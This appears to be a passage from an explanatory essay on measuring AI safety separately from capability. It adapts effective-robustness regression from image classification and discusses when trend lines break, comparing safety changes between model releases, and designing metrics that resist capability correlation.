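1. Choose a set of ordinary models that have not received the safety method in question.
2. Fit a line that predicts safety from capability.
3. Use the line to predict the new model's safety score.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.

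The idea comes from image classification, where models usually do worse on new photographs than on the standard test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to know whether methods that claimed to fix this did more than raise accuracy in general. They tested 204 models trained to label images from the ImageNet dataset and fitted the trend to the 78 that had no special robustness training. They call the distance from the trend *effective robustness*:

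$$D = y - \beta(x), \qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\operatorname{logit}(x) + b$$

Here x is accuracy on the standard test, y is accuracy on the new images, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. If the trend line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6 on the logit scale, it predicts new-test scores of 68.7% and 83.2%. The first model is then 6.3 points above the trend, and the second is 7.2 points below it despite scoring higher on both tests.

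A modification can also move a model above the trend while making it less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each modified model with its original version, and call the change in accuracy on the new test *relative robustness*. On one test built from video frames, models trained to resist small malicious changes to images were on average 6.7 points above the trend. But those built on the ResNet-50 network were on average 8.5 points less accurate than without this training. The equivalent for a language model would be a safety method that lowers its capability and leaves it less safe than before, but still safer than other models of that lower capability.

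In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image classification models. Across 1,060 of them, accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a new test of the same kind, after both scores were transformed to make their relationship more linear. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the trend line but not off it. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the same measure to language models, comparing scores on one question-answering dataset with average scores on others.

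The relation between safety and capability is much weaker. Suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across 26 models. If capability explained 99.5% of the variance, a new model of average capability would stand out if its safety score were about 2.3 points from the regression line. With a correlation of 0.80, typical of the strongest in Ren and colleagues' study, the score would have to be about 19 points from the line. The method can therefore identify exceptional models but not modest improvements.

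Ordinary models for fitting the line are also hard to find. Most image classifiers had no robustness training, but developers give nearly all chat models some safety training. A line fitted to chat models would therefore describe the industry's usual safety practice at the time, and a new model could rise above it just because its developer trained it to refuse more requests.

### When the trend breaks

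Later work found that the line can fail in several ways, even in image classification. On Camelyon17, a test of recognising tumours in tissue samples, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, or chance, to 95% on samples from a new one. In a wild animal identification task, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on the animal photographs. Anyone who measured one group against the other's line would mistake the difference in training data for a difference in robustness.

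The relation can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which the models that did best on familiar data did worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that adding wrong labels to the training data produced such a reversal. In an experiment with satellite images, the relation stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fully fitted the wrong labels. So a trend can depend on details of training that its scatterplot doesn't show.

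The most relevant problem for safety research is the choice of reference test, the one on the horizontal axis. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned web images. The web-trained models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference test was drawn from one of the web datasets. In both cases, the reference test did not match the training data of the models that looked more robust, which lowered their scores on that test and therefore their predicted scores on the new images.

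Shi and colleagues predict the new score from both reference tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane. For models trained on the web dataset LAION, the average distance fell from 5.96 points with ImageNet alone to zero with both tests. On one set of new images, the share of variance explained rose from 22% to 98%.

The same thing could happen with safety scores. A model trained heavily on mathematics might look much safer than its score on a knowledge test predicts, but much less safe than its mathematics score predicts. Using several capability scores would reduce the problem, but each adds a term to a regression fitted to few models. Shi and colleagues' method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which developers of closed models rarely disclose.

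### Changes between releases

A developer's products often share habits that persist from one release to the next, such as a strict or permissive refusal policy. Comparing changes instead of levels removes them:

1. Pair each model with its predecessor in the same product line.
2. Subtract the old capability and safety scores from the new ones.
3. Plot the changes in safety against the changes in capability.
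4. Fit a line with an intercept, which absorbs any change in safety common to all the releases.

The slope is evidence of whether releases with larger capability gains also have larger safety gains. If the three models in each of the hypothetical families K, L and M were successive releases, every update would raise capability by 10 points and lower safety by 5.

But if every product line changed by the same amount, the comparison would not show whether capability caused the decline, because anything else that developers did with each release would explain it equally well. The comparison needs product lines whose capability improved by different amounts. Even then, confounding by release date remains if developers that make larger capability gains also make larger improvements in safety training.

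The audit's scores allow three comparisons of this kind, although Wang and colleagues did not make them.

| Update | GPQA | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent safety | R-Judge balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | +12.7 | +0.13 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1-mini | +24.8 | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B | +3.3 | −0.39 | −0.04 | +0.07 |

The changes in GPQA and AgentHarm have a perfect rank correlation, but with only three pairs, chance alone would produce a perfect correlation in that direction one time in six. The Llama update is more informative because it halved AgentHarm safety, a fall of about four standard errors, while GPQA scores barely changed. Something other than the knowledge and reasoning that GPQA measures probably caused the fall, though the audit ran each model only once. The GPQA scores come from the developers, so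 a change in how a company ran the test could also look like a change in capability.

Subtraction also magnifies noise. If old and new scores have the same variance and reliability R, and correlate with each other at q, the reliability of the change is

$$\frac{R-q}{1-q}$$

If old and new scores each have a reliability of 0.96, the reliability of the change between them is 0.80 when the scores correlate at 0.80, and 0.60 when they correlate at 0.90. Noise therefore makes up a larger share of the measured changes when each release more closely resembles its predecessor.

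### Norms or metric design

These designs work only if researchers keep using them, and Ren and colleagues doubt that they will. They note that early research on image corruption used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work moved towards evaluations more closely tied to capability. Once a metric that correlates with capability becomes popular, people who want a better score will be under pressure to use a stronger model rather than a better safety method.

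Their example from language models is BBQ's questions with clear answers. The benchmark's creators presented these as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that test for bias, but Ren and colleagues say developers including Google DeepMind have reported scores on them as safety results. They therefore want the metric itself to exclude capability, the way calibration error removes the accuracy term from the Brier score. They acknowledge that some norms last, such as the common practice of holding the model constant in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

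A benchmark uncorrelated with capability in one sample of models may be correlated in the next, which makes the metric difficult to rely on. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 model had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images performed close to chance on these photographs, while among more accurate models, scores rose rapidly with accuracy on ordinary images. Among the weaker models, ImageNet-A scores would have seemed almost unrelated to general accuracy. Ren and colleagues later found a correlation of 97.9% between the two.

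Successful safety research could also make safety benchmark scores correlate with capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* says that the ideal training technique would improve as many safety properties as possible along with capability. If researchers found one, benchmarks chosen for their low correlation with capability would become correlated because the technique worked. A low correlation therefore cannot be a permanent requirement for a good safety benchmark.

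A metric whose formula removes accuracy, such as calibration error, is more durable than a benchmark selected because its correlation with capability happened to be low. Stronger models could still be better calibrated, and few safety properties have a formula that separates them so neatly from capability.

A benchmark can also enforce the norm by scoring the change that a safety method produces in a fixed set of models, so that nobody can improve the score by submitting a stronger model. The organisers would have to replace the models as they became outdated. They would also have to test capability, because otherwise a method could score well by making the models incompetent.
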